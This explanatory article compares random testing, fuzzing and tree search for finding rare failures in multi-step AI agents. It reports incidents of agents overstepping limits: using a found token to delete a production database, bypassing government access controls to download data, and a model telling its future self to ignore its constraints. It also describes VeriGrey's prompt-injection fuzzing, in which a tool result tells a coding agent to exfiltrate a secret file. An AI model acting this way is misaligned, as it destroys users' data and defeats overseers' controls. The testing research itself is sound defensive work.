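# Fuzzing and Monte Carlo Tree Search for Finding Hidden Failures in Multi-Step AI Agents

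## Agents, trajectories and rare failures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps. Testing an agent means running it on tasks and checking whether it does anything it should not. This is hard because an agent may behave well in nearly every run and do serious damage in one, after an unusual sequence of its own choices and responses from the systems around it. Testers can look for such sequences in several ways. Random testing draws runs independently from a fixed distribution. Fuzzing changes earlier inputs and keeps the changed versions that lead to something new. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of choices and spends more runs on the branches that look promising.

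### How an agent works

A language model on its own reads and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program called a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model the user's task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to search files, run a command or send an email. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a reply without a tool request or the harness ends the run.

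A test therefore covers more than the model, as Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out. The "agent under test" is the model together with its harness, tools and instructions. For testing purposes, the same model with a different harness or different tools is a different agent.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the loop a compact notation. At step *k* the model receives a context, which contains every earlier message, and generates an output *G<sub>k</sub>*. The environment then returns a response *R<sub>k</sub>*. The trajectory of a run with *K* steps is everything in order, joined end to end:

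$$\tau = (C_1,\; G_1, R_1,\; \ldots,\; G_K, R_K)$$

Here *C<sub>1</sub>* is the opening text, which contains the instructions and the task, and the dots stand for the steps in between. An environment response is anything the agent receives from outside, whether a tool result, a web page or a message from the user. At least in harnesses that keep the full history, each output depends on everything to its left, so a misleading response at step 2 is still in the text at step 20, along with whatever the model wrote because of it.

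### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A staging environment is a copy of the system that developers use for trials. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, looked for an access token, and used the one it found to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That single call destroyed the live database and the backups. It took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

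The failure depended on several conditions. The credentials had to fail, and the agent had to be able to find a token with permissions that reached beyond staging. Railway's system had to accept a deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups had to be on the same volume as the live data. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the run would probably have ended as a nuisance or an easy repair. TechSpot noted that Crane himself blamed these surroundings more than the model. Nobody knows how often the same agent would have done the same thing given the same job and conditions, and the rate could be one run in three or one in ten thousand.

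Such cases keep turning up. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to renumber pages, and that he recovered the files from Dropbox. The research organisation METR lists incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had reached 44 by June. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents by mid-October. Some of these occurred while the company was training or testing its models. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and the company often learned of them months later.

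### Judges, budgets and what makes a failure hidden

Someone or something has to decide whether a trajectory counts as a failure. That is the judge, which software testers call an oracle. It may be a person, a second language model with written criteria, or a few lines of code. For the PocketOS case a short script would do: check whether the live database still exists. Anthropic draws a useful distinction here between the trajectory and the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, while the airline's database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only the last message would pass that run. (Judges also make subtler errors, so a confirmed failure is one that somebody has checked against what the agent did.)

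The budget is the limit on the runs, time, tokens or money a test may use. Agents use it up quickly. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of agents fixing bugs in real software, which took 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls. Each run averaged roughly 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls. Nobody can try everything at that rate, so the main question is which runs to do.

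A test can miss a failure simply because the failure is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They measure the probability that a model's output shows the unwanted behaviour for a fixed query, and for many queries this probability is small but above zero. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses will sometimes get a harmful answer if it is asked often enough. Their experiments use single queries, but the argument about scale does not depend on that. OpenAI has disclosed that, during a training run, a model left notes telling its future self to disregard its normal constraints. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI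 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

An agent's failure may also stay hidden because it appears only after several particular steps. In one of the cases that OpenAI marked "critical", a government website blocked an internal model's request, and the model then found a way around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. A tester whose practice website never refuses a request could run that agent for a year without seeing this behaviour. Rarity and dependence on earlier steps often go together, since a sequence of four uncommon events is itself uncommon, but they call for different remedies. More runs make a merely improbable failure easier to find, but they can't reveal one whose conditions the test never creates.

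### Two things a search can vary

A tester can change what the environment returns. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) does this to look for security holes. In its leading example, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has connected a security scanner that an attacker secretly controls. The scanner returns ordinary warnings for a while and then, in place of a result, an instruction to read a secret file and send its contents to an outside address. The testers act as the scanner and try one wording of the instruction after another. A tester can also simulate faults that involve no attacker, by making a tool time out, return nothing, or return last week's data.

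The agent's own outputs can also vary between runs of the same task. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, study only this source of variation. They treat the environment's response to a given tool call as fixed and search the different outputs that the model could have produced. They argue that ordinary safety tests confuse what the agent "happened to produce" on one run with what it "could produce".

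A small difference between runs can change whether an agent succeeds, as in two runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined. The agent had to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory they should have been identical. The first 93 tokens were the same, but at token 94 one run continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. The runs differed because rounding errors and the way the hardware groups requests together shift the probabilities slightly, which occasionally makes a different token the most likely. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent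 it.

The two sources affect each other. A different output leads to a different tool call, which brings back a different response, as with the two searches of Django. Distinguishing them is still useful because a tester can usually set the environment's responses, but can only sample the agent's outputs or laboriously enumerate them.

### Why one run tells so little

A single run contains only one sample of the agent's outputs and one sequence of responses, so even ordinary performance scores can vary between runs. On one expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Scores varied most on complex tasks that span several applications, where there are more points at which runs can diverge.

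Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst run by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once and only 15.5 per cent every time. Five attempts therefore gave mixed results on more than a third of the tasks, and a single attempt would not have shown that both outcomes were possible. These were ordinary failures to fix a bug, and a single run will almost always miss a harmful action that occurs only once in a thousand runs.

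Safety tests have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues chose prompts on which four models had all behaved safely in a single run that always chose the most likely token, then searched alternative trajectories. Llama-3.1 70B did best on these prompts, with an average safety score of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the judge found nothing unsafe among the trajectories explored. Because the search goes deeper where unsafe behaviour seems likely, the score is a poor estimate of how often a user would encounter such behaviour, but it is good evidence that the first run missed some.

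A fixed benchmark has hundreds of tasks, but each task comes with only one set of files, one database and one set of working tools. Running the benchmark ten times samples the agent's outputs ten times in the same surroundings. The tools will not time out unless someone has arranged for them to. A tester can also make the opposite mistake of preparing hundreds of awkward environments but running the agent only once in each. These runs can miss a failure that occurs in one of the environments on only one attempt in twenty.

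In fuzzing, a "seed" is an input that the tester changes to make new ones, and Zhang and colleagues use the word this way for the hostile messages they start from. In most other computing, a seed is the number that fixes a random number generator so that its draws can be repeated. From here on, we call the first a *starting input* and the second a *random seed*. Fixing the random seed repeats the draws but does not guarantee the same trajectory, because rounding can still shift the underlying probabilities.

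### An example with 625 combinations

Suppose a company asks its agent to delete a duplicate customer record. Two records have the same name, but one is in use and the other is an empty copy. Before deleting anything, the agent makes four tool calls, always in the same order. It searches for the name, opens the record, looks up that record's orders, and fetches the customer list. Each of the four responses can take five forms: correct, empty, an error message, out of date, or cut short, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations.

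Exactly one of the 625 cases is fatal. In that case, the search result is cut short and shows only the record in use. Opening that record gives an error, so the agent never sees the details. The order lookup comes back empty, which makes the record look unused. The final list is out of date and still labels that record as the duplicate, so the agent deletes it. In the other 624 cases, the agent deletes the right record or stops and asks. The judge is a script that compares the database before and after the run, and it makes no mistakes.

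For simplicity, the agent always does the same thing when it gets the same four responses, so the environment is the only source of variation. Real agents can act differently even when the responses are the same. If the fatal combination led to the wrong deletion in only one run out of ten, a tester who tried that combination once would have a 90% chance of missing the failure.

The agent fails only when all four responses are faulty at once. An ordinary benchmark would miss this because it would try only the combination in which all four are correct. Breaking one response at a time would add 16 combinations (four positions, four faulty forms each) and still find nothing. Even testing every combination with up to three faults would cover 369 of the 625 without finding a failure. The number of combinations also grows fast with the length of the task: ten responses with five forms each give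 9,765,625. The 625 combinations a tester can set up are not equally likely in use, where correct responses are far more common than faulty ones.

The judge's verdict gives a tester very little guidance. A run with three of the four fatal responses gets the same verdict as a run with none, because the right record survives in both. To see that the first run came closer to failure, the tester has to look elsewhere in the trajectory, for instance at whether the agent went ahead after an error when it would normally have tried again.

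## The case for random testing

Random testing is the simplest of the three methods. For the duplicate customer record, it means choosing one of the five forms at random for each of the four responses, starting the agent, and repeating this regardless of the result. Random testing has proved hard to beat, although software engineers long regarded it as the worst way to choose tests because it ignores everything the tester knows about the program. It also produces an estimate of how often the agent fails, which a search designed to find failures does not produce on its own.

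### How many runs a failure takes

Let *p* be the probability that one run ends in failure, so that the run passes with probability 1 − *p*. Because the runs are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In the example, one combination in 625 is fatal and the tester gives every combination the same chance, so *p* is 1/625. The first failure takes 625 runs on average, but the wait varies widely. A tester has an even chance of seeing the failure within 433 runs and a 63% chance within 625, and needs 1,871 runs for a 95% chance. The same formula gives the figures for other failure rates:

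| Failure rate | Average runs to first failure | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 625 | 625 | 433 | 1,871 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 |

Random testing becomes very demanding at the three million runs in the last row. If each run used as many tokens as one of Bjarnason and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, the total would be about 1.3 trillion tokens, fifty times what their whole experiment used. If each run lasted ten minutes, running them one after another would take 57 years.

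### What a clean result is worth

Many tests of a good agent find no failures at all. Suppose *n* runs all pass. If the true failure rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs would all be clean less than one time in twenty.

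Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, and advises using it when there are more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for fewer trials. *REIN* (2026) applies the rule to language models that never produce a correct answer in a batch of samples. With 8 samples, the exact upper limit is 31.2%, while the 3/*n* rule gives 37.5%. With 64 samples, the figures are 4.57% and 4.69%.

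In the customer-record example, 625 random runs would all pass 37% of the time. The tester could then correctly say that the failure rate was below 0.48% (it is actually 0.16%), but would not have found the fatal combination.

A tester who sees failures can still bound the failure rate, but needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of software trained by trial and error to control simulated systems, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

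All of this depends on what *n* counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that when AI developers report results of zero or nearly zero, their counts often can't be used directly in such a formula. One Anthropic result counted challenges, with thirty attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Thirty attempts at each of ten challenges make 300 runs but sample only ten challenges, so seeing no failures does not establish that the failure rate on a new challenge is below 1%.

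*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that, on an airline customer-service benchmark, an inexpensive model succeeded on 29.6% of single trials and on all five trials for 8.0% of the tasks. If every task had the same 29.6% chance of success, the model would succeed five times in a row on only about 0.2% of tasks. The chance of success must therefore differ greatly between tasks, so running one task five times reveals much less about the next task than running five tasks once each.

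### What independence buys

Random runs don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at once. A thousand copies of the agent would cut the 57 years to three weeks. A method that uses earlier results to choose the next run has to wait for those results. It can do runs in batches, but each batch can start only after the one before it finishes.

Independence also makes the failure rate easy to estimate. If *k* of *n* runs fail, *k*/*n* is an unbiased estimate of *p*, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test it averages out to the true rate for the distribution the tester sampled. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses such a count to check a more elaborate estimator. The count was 8 failures in 100,000 runs, which puts the rate between about 3.5 and 16 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. This range is wide for so many runs, but calculating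 it requires no theory of how the failure happens.

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs will, on average, overstate the failure rate, because early failures produce very large estimates. In the customer-record example, these estimates would average about 1.0%, more than six times the true rate.

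Finally, random testing needs no feedback signal, so a bad signal cannot mislead it. A guided search has to decide which runs look promising before it has found a failure. If it favours unfamiliar sequences of tool calls, it may use up its runs on behaviour that is odd but harmless. Simple signals can also miss some failures. In the airline tests, no tool returned an error when the agent broke the company's policy, so tool errors could not have guided a search to those failures. Random testing needs only a judge that recognises the violation at the end of a run. Without a reliable judge, the measured failure rate will be wrong however many runs there are.

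### Random with respect to what?

"Random testing" can refer to three quite different tests, so the term doesn't fully describe a test unless the tester also names the distribution.

Running the same prompt many times in the same environment samples only the agent's own outputs. In the customer-record example, the detection formula would still hold, but *p* would be zero.

Varying the environment gives the failure a chance to occur, and the size of that chance depends on how the tester varies it. The figure of 1 in 625 comes from treating all five forms of each response as equally likely. Suppose instead that each response is correct about 87% of the time, as it might be with rather unreliable tools, and that each of the four faults occurs 3.2% of the time. The fatal combination then has a probability of 0.032<sup>4</sup>, or about one in a million. The agent and the failure are the same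 as before, but a 95% chance of finding it now takes three million runs instead of 1,871. (This assumes that the faults occur independently. A single outage that broke several tools at once could make the combination much more likely.)

Testers should therefore use equal chances to find the failure and realistic ones to estimate how often customers will lose a record. They can also draw rare faults more often and correct the estimate by weighting the results, but an unweighted count from the equal-chance test estimates how often customers would lose a record if tools failed four times out of five.

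In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So used random text to crash between a quarter and a third of the programs they tested. But an agent that receives random characters will usually just ask what the user meant. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) describe a similar problem with a program that reads XML, a structured file format. Nearly all random strings are invalid XML, so a tester could show that the program handles more than 99.9% of possible inputs correctly without ever giving it a valid file.

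### When a smarter method costs too much

The obvious alternative to random testing is partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests at least one from each. For an agent, one class might contain every run in which the order lookup fails. Partition testing ought to work better than random testing, since random draws will hit some classes repeatedly and miss others.

In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated random and partition testing and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 classes and ran one partition test in each. Each class had a 2% chance that nearly all its inputs would cause failures; otherwise, fewer than 5% would. The difference between the methods was small. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing was more cost-effective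 if dividing up the inputs made each partition test cost over 28% more than a random test.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found this result surprising and looked for conditions under which it would fail. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, they varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the failure rates. Partition testing was nearly always more effective, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in every variation of the original model. Even if all the failures are in one class and every input in that class fails, random testing is about 63% as effective with the same number of tests. In the customer-record example, which is such a case, testing each of the 625 combinations once is certain to find the failure, while 625 random runs find it 63% of the time.

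Hamlet and Taylor point out an important weakness in these simulations. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs on average, far more than released software should. Hamlet and Taylor also found that partition testing does better when the tester knows roughly where failures are likely and makes small classes there. Later work weakened the case for random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong. By 2001, when Ntafos published *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, much of the research concerned a version of partition testing that gives each class a number of tests in proportion to its size. For the same number of tests, that version is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. The remaining case for random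 testing is therefore mostly that it takes less effort.

Böhme and Paul made the argument about testing time precise. They imagine an ideal systematic method that never tests the same class of inputs twice, where the inputs in a class either all fail or all pass. A random test takes one unit of time, and a systematic test takes *c* units because the method has to analyse the program first. They ask which method is quicker to reach classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. They call *x* the degree of confidence, which is different from the statistical confidence in the 3/*n* rule.

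The systematic method reaches new classes at a steady pace. Random testing starts quickly but slows down as more of its draws land in classes it has already visited. With 1,000 equal classes, 15 of them faulty, and *c* equal to 2, random testing has found about eight errors after 800 units of time and the systematic method has found six. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the systematic method is ahead from then on.

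For any program, and for *x* of at least about 63%, the systematic method can be quicker on average only if its cost per test stays below this approximate bound:

$$c < \frac{1}{e\,x - e\,x^2} = \frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}$$

Here *e* is about 2.718. For *x* = 0.9, the bound is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, even the ideal systematic method is less efficient than random testing once its tests take more than 41 milliseconds. For *x* = 0.99, the bound rises to about 37 because random testing takes a long time to reach the last few classes. The bound favors the systematic method. In simulations with *x* = 0.99, the actual break-even ratio of test times never exceeded 7.

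In the customer-record example, the systematic method amounts to shuffling a list of the 625 combinations and working through it. This has a 95% chance of finding the failure within 594 runs, compared with 1,871 for random testing, so it is more efficient unless each run takes over 3.15 times the resources. Shuffling a list takes almost no computation, so a sensible tester would do it. But the advantage almost disappears in larger spaces. With ten responses instead of four, 10,000 random draws would contain only about five repeats, so avoiding them saves very little.

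The advantage of working through a shuffled list over random testing also shrinks when agents are unpredictable. Böhme and Paul assume that an input that fails once will always fail. If the fatal combination leads to the wrong deletion only one time in ten, random testing needs 6,250 runs on average, and working through the shuffled list repeatedly needs about 5,938. That saves 5% of the runs, compared with half when the combination fails every time.

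However, the argument about the overhead of guidance is weaker for agents. An ordinary program may run in milliseconds, so any analysis between tests is slow by comparison. If choosing an agent's next run takes 20,000 tokens and the run itself takes 426,000, *c* is only 1.05. Some guidance uses much more computation than that, and a tester can't assume that the benefit is worth it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) re-examined a fuzzer with computationally heavy guidance whose designers had never compared it with random testing.

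### The same trajectories again and again

The main objection to random testing is that it mostly repeats the agent's usual behaviour. Lin and colleagues argue that because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, unsafe behaviour tends to lie in unlikely trajectories, which random sampling of an agent's outputs seldom reaches. Random sampling has also failed to find near-collisions in simulated aircraft encounters.

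Random testing did badly in one of Böhme and Paul's own simulations, where a few classes contained nearly all the inputs and most of the 1,000 classes each contained less than a millionth of them. The small classes were more likely to be faulty. After 10,000 tests, random testing had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. The systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and still match random testing. An agent's trajectories probably resemble this simulation more than one with 1,000 equal classes, since a few routine ways of doing a task account for most runs.

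But the common trajectories are the ones users meet. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare testing methods by how reliable the software is after developers have fixed the faults found. They point out that testing on the same distribution as real use tends to find the most frequent failures first, whereas a method that searches for bugs may find many that hardly ever occur. Suppose an agent has two faults, one causing failure in 1 run out of 100 and the other in 1 out of 100,000. Random testing has a 95% chance of finding the common fault within 299 runs, and fixing it removes 99.9% of all failures. If a search found only the rare fault, fixing it would remove about 0.1%.

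This is a good reply when failures are about equally harmful and the test distribution matches actual use. Frankl and colleagues state both conditions. They measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes failure, and they warn that the test inputs must be truly representative. Before release, a developer may not know what users will ask the agent to do, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

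Failures also differ in how much harm they do. An agent that deletes a company's database once in a million runs has a very low failure rate, but at a million runs a day it would delete one database a day on average. Although Hamlet and Taylor are sceptical about partition testing, they recommend it for catastrophic failures, because these may be so rare that they first appear in use, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

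Böhme and Paul propose starting with random testing and tracking how long each new discovery takes. The tester switches to systematic testing once the expected wait for the next discovery is longer than a systematic test takes. If a random test is equally likely to hit each class and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, the switch comes when random testing has reached half of the classes. In their simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

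## The case for fuzzing

Random testing doesn't use information from passing runs, so although a run may come within one response of a failure, the next run starts from scratch. Fuzzing tries to build on such near misses by keeping the inputs that triggered new behavior. If a failure requires four unusual responses, fuzzing can find them one at a time. With agents, the hard part is deciding what should count as new behavior.

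### The fuzzing loop

The word "fuzzing" comes from fuzz, a program Miller and colleagues wrote after a stormy night when noise on a phone line garbled one author's commands and crashed the programs that received them. Their tests used no feedback, so they were a form of random testing. The next big step was coverage guidance, which became standard after Michał Zalewski released the fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) in 2013. AFL records which parts of a program's code each input runs, and keeps the inputs that reach a new part. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) mentions that AFL has produced valid JPEG images from an almost empty starting file, which random characters would practically never do.

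Coverage-guided fuzzers run roughly the same loop:

1. Choose a starting input from a queue. At the outset, the queue holds whatever inputs the tester supplied.
2. Decide how many variants to make from it. Fuzzing researchers call this number the input's energy.
3. Change the input at random to make a variant. AFL flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, and deletes or inserts blocks of data.
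4. Run the program on the variant and record what happens.
5. If the program fails, save the variant as a failure. If the program did something new, add the variant to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.

The fuzzer repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has made all the variants, then goes back to step 1. It stops when the budget runs out.

AFL decides whether a variant is new by counting how often the program passes from one block of code to another. A variant is new if it causes a transition that no earlier input caused, or causes one twice when earlier inputs did so only once. Running a loop 102 times instead of 101 doesn't count as new, because such trivial differences would soon fill the queue.

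The number of variants matters because fuzzers, like random testing, tend to repeat themselves. Böhme and colleagues give the example of a program that reads images. The program may have a 90% chance of rejecting an altered version of a valid image, and a 99.999% chance of rejecting an altered version of an invalid one. A fuzzer that makes the same number of variants of every input in its queue will therefore spend most of its time testing how the program rejects bad files.

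They describe this with a table of probabilities. Let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be the chance that a variant of an input that follows path *i* through the code will follow path *j*. Getting from path *i* to path *j* then takes 1/*p<sub>ij</sub>* variants on average. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so their fuzzer, AFLFast, makes only a few variants of an input at first and exponentially more each time it returns to that input. It also makes fewer variants of inputs whose paths it has already seen often. In 24-hour tests, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL did, and three more that AFL missed in all eight of its runs.

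Fuzzing an agent takes far more compute than fuzzing an ordinary program. AFL often makes 80,000 variants of one starting input, which takes about a minute. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 426,000 tokens per agent run. At that rate, 80,000 runs would use 34 billion tokens, more than their entire experiment used. A fuzzer for agents may have only a hundred runs, so it needs a detailed feedback signal from each one.

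### Seventeen runs instead of 625

In the customer-record example, the input is the four responses that the agent receives. Suppose that after each run the tester can see how many of these responses, counting from the first, had the effect needed to cause the wrong deletion. The tester might see this from the record that the agent opened, or from a remark in its working notes that the record looks unused. The search keeps the responses that had the needed effect and draws the rest again.

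Each response has five possible forms, so the search makes four wrong draws on average before it draws the right one. For four responses, that makes 16 wrong draws. Each of them spoils one run, and then comes one run in which everything is right, so the search needs 17 runs on average. With one response still to find it needs 5, with two it needs 9, and with three it needs 13. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of drawing the right form of response *i*, the average is

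$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right)=1+4\times 4=17$$

Random testing has to draw all four right forms in the same run, so the waiting times multiply instead of adding up:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{p_i}=5^4=625$$

The main argument for fuzzing agents is that guided search needs far fewer runs than random testing, and the gap widens quickly as tasks get longer. For a 95% chance of finding the failure, the guided search needs 34 runs, working through a shuffled list needs 594, and random testing needs 1,871. With ten responses, the guided search needs 41 runs on average and random testing needs 9,765,625.

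The argument depends on the traces, however. If the search loses sight of its progress partway through, it has to guess all the remaining responses at once:

| Right responses that leave a trace | Average runs to the failure |
|---|---|
| First three | 17 |
| First two | 33 |
| First only | 129 |
| None | 625 |

The fourth response needs no trace of its own, because the deletion itself reveals it. (If the tester could recognise each right response even when the ones before it were wrong, the average would fall to 9.8 runs.)

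Without traces, the advantage disappears, and a real fuzzer can do worse than random testing. Suppose it starts from the ordinary case, in which all four responses are correct, and changes one response at a time. No variant does anything visibly new, so the fuzzer discards each one and returns to the ordinary case. The fatal combination differs from that case in all four responses, so the fuzzer never reaches it, whereas random testing eventually would.

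Too many traces are also a problem. The figure of 17 assumes that the search can tell the right form of a response from the four wrong ones, but a fuzzer only detects whether behavior is new. If each of the five forms made the agent behave differently, the fuzzer would keep them all and end up with hundreds of queued inputs and no basis for choosing among them. A useful signal has to respond only to the few differences between runs that bring the agent closer to failure.

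Some kinds of unpredictability in the agent do less damage. If the fatal combination led to the wrong deletion only one time in ten, but the first three traces still appeared reliably, the guided search would need 62 runs on average, compared with 6,250 for random testing.

### Why code coverage says little about an agent

AFL's signal works because an ordinary program usually runs different code to do different things. An agent mostly does not, because its harness repeats the same loop at every step. Zhang and colleagues point out that Google's coding agent runs the same code whether the model decides to read a file or change one. The decision takes place in the model, which performs much the same arithmetic, with different numbers, on any text it receives.

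A fuzzer guided by code coverage would therefore find almost no new coverage after a handful of runs. It would discard nearly every variant, including one that had just made the agent overwrite a file for the first time.

Code coverage is still useful for the tools that agents call, since these are ordinary programs. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) fuzzed such tools directly, building on a coverage-guided fuzzer, and verified bugs in 343 of the 3,405 tools tested. Because a tool can fail without crashing, the researchers wrote checks for other violations. For example, a tool that is supposed to stay inside one folder may read a file elsewhere and return the contents normally. The tests show how a tool handles bad arguments, but not whether an agent would send them.

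Even in an ordinary program, code coverage can be a poor guide when the interesting behaviour comes after many valid steps. *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a small chess program. The program is not an AI agent, although language-model agents helped set up the paper's fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz. A player types moves as coordinates, and the program rejects illegal ones. It contains a known bug that appears only if the player clears a path for a white knight, moves the knight off the edge of the board and then asks to see the board.

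ASA-Fuzz uses the position of the pieces as its feedback signal. It keeps an input if the game reaches a position that no earlier input produced, and it uses the current position to work out moves that are likely to be legal. Yin and colleagues compared it with AFL++, an improved version of AFL, and two other fuzzers. Each fuzzer ran for two hours from the same seven starting inputs. AFL++ covered slightly more code, with about 470 transitions against 450, but ASA-Fuzz reached 929 times as many positions. The median input that ASA-Fuzz kept contained about 25 moves that changed the board, compared with about 3 for AFL++, probably because AFL++ spent most of its time on the code that rejects bad input.

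SGFuzz, another of the fuzzers, also tracked the program's internal state, so it could recognise a new position. But it changed its inputs without regard for the rules of chess and therefore seldom reached one. Its median was only about 2 moves.

The comparison favours ASA-Fuzz because Yin and colleagues scored all the fuzzers on what ASA-Fuzz collects. They studied only one program and did not report whether any fuzzer triggered the known bug. But their result shows that two fuzzers can cover almost the same code and still test very different behaviour.

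### Tool calls as a feedback signal

VeriGrey, the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, replaces code coverage with an agent's sequence of tool calls. A small wrapper around each tool records its name and arguments. VeriGrey changes one input, a hostile message hidden in a tool result, and a failure occurs when the agent carries out a harmful task described in the message.

If the agent makes a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey adds the message to the queue. It then makes up to three variants of the message, one each for a new tool, a new transition between two tools and a new sequence. For each variant, VeriGrey gives a language model the old message and the calls that followed it, and asks for a better version. The model must also connect the harmful task to the user's request, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging.

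This signal would help only a little in the customer-record example. That agent calls the same four tools in the same order whatever it receives, so the tool names provide no useful information before the last step. The arguments would show which record it opened. If the agent opens the record in use only when the search result is cut short, the arguments are enough to identify the right first response, and the average falls from 625 runs to 129. To do better, the tester would have to look at something else, such as what the agent writes between calls.

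Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated systems for office work, messaging, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks, and they ran a separate campaign for each one with every model and method. A campaign had on average 8.7 harmful tasks to accomplish and ended after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if the fuzzer had accomplished them all. Hand-written scripts judged the outcomes. The score is the share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out at least once:

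| Model | Baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

A task counts toward these percentages even if the agent carried it out only once in 100 runs, and the fuzzer chose those runs because they looked promising, so the percentages are not failure rates.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare VeriGrey with AgentVigil, an existing fuzzer for hostile messages, but its code was not public, so they built a similar tool as their baseline. It keeps every message, makes one variant of each, and asks a language model for a new version without mentioning the user's task. The baseline is therefore a fuzzer without feedback, not random testing. Because VeriGrey both uses feedback and tells the model about the user's task, its 33-point gain with GPT-4.1 does not measure the value of feedback alone.

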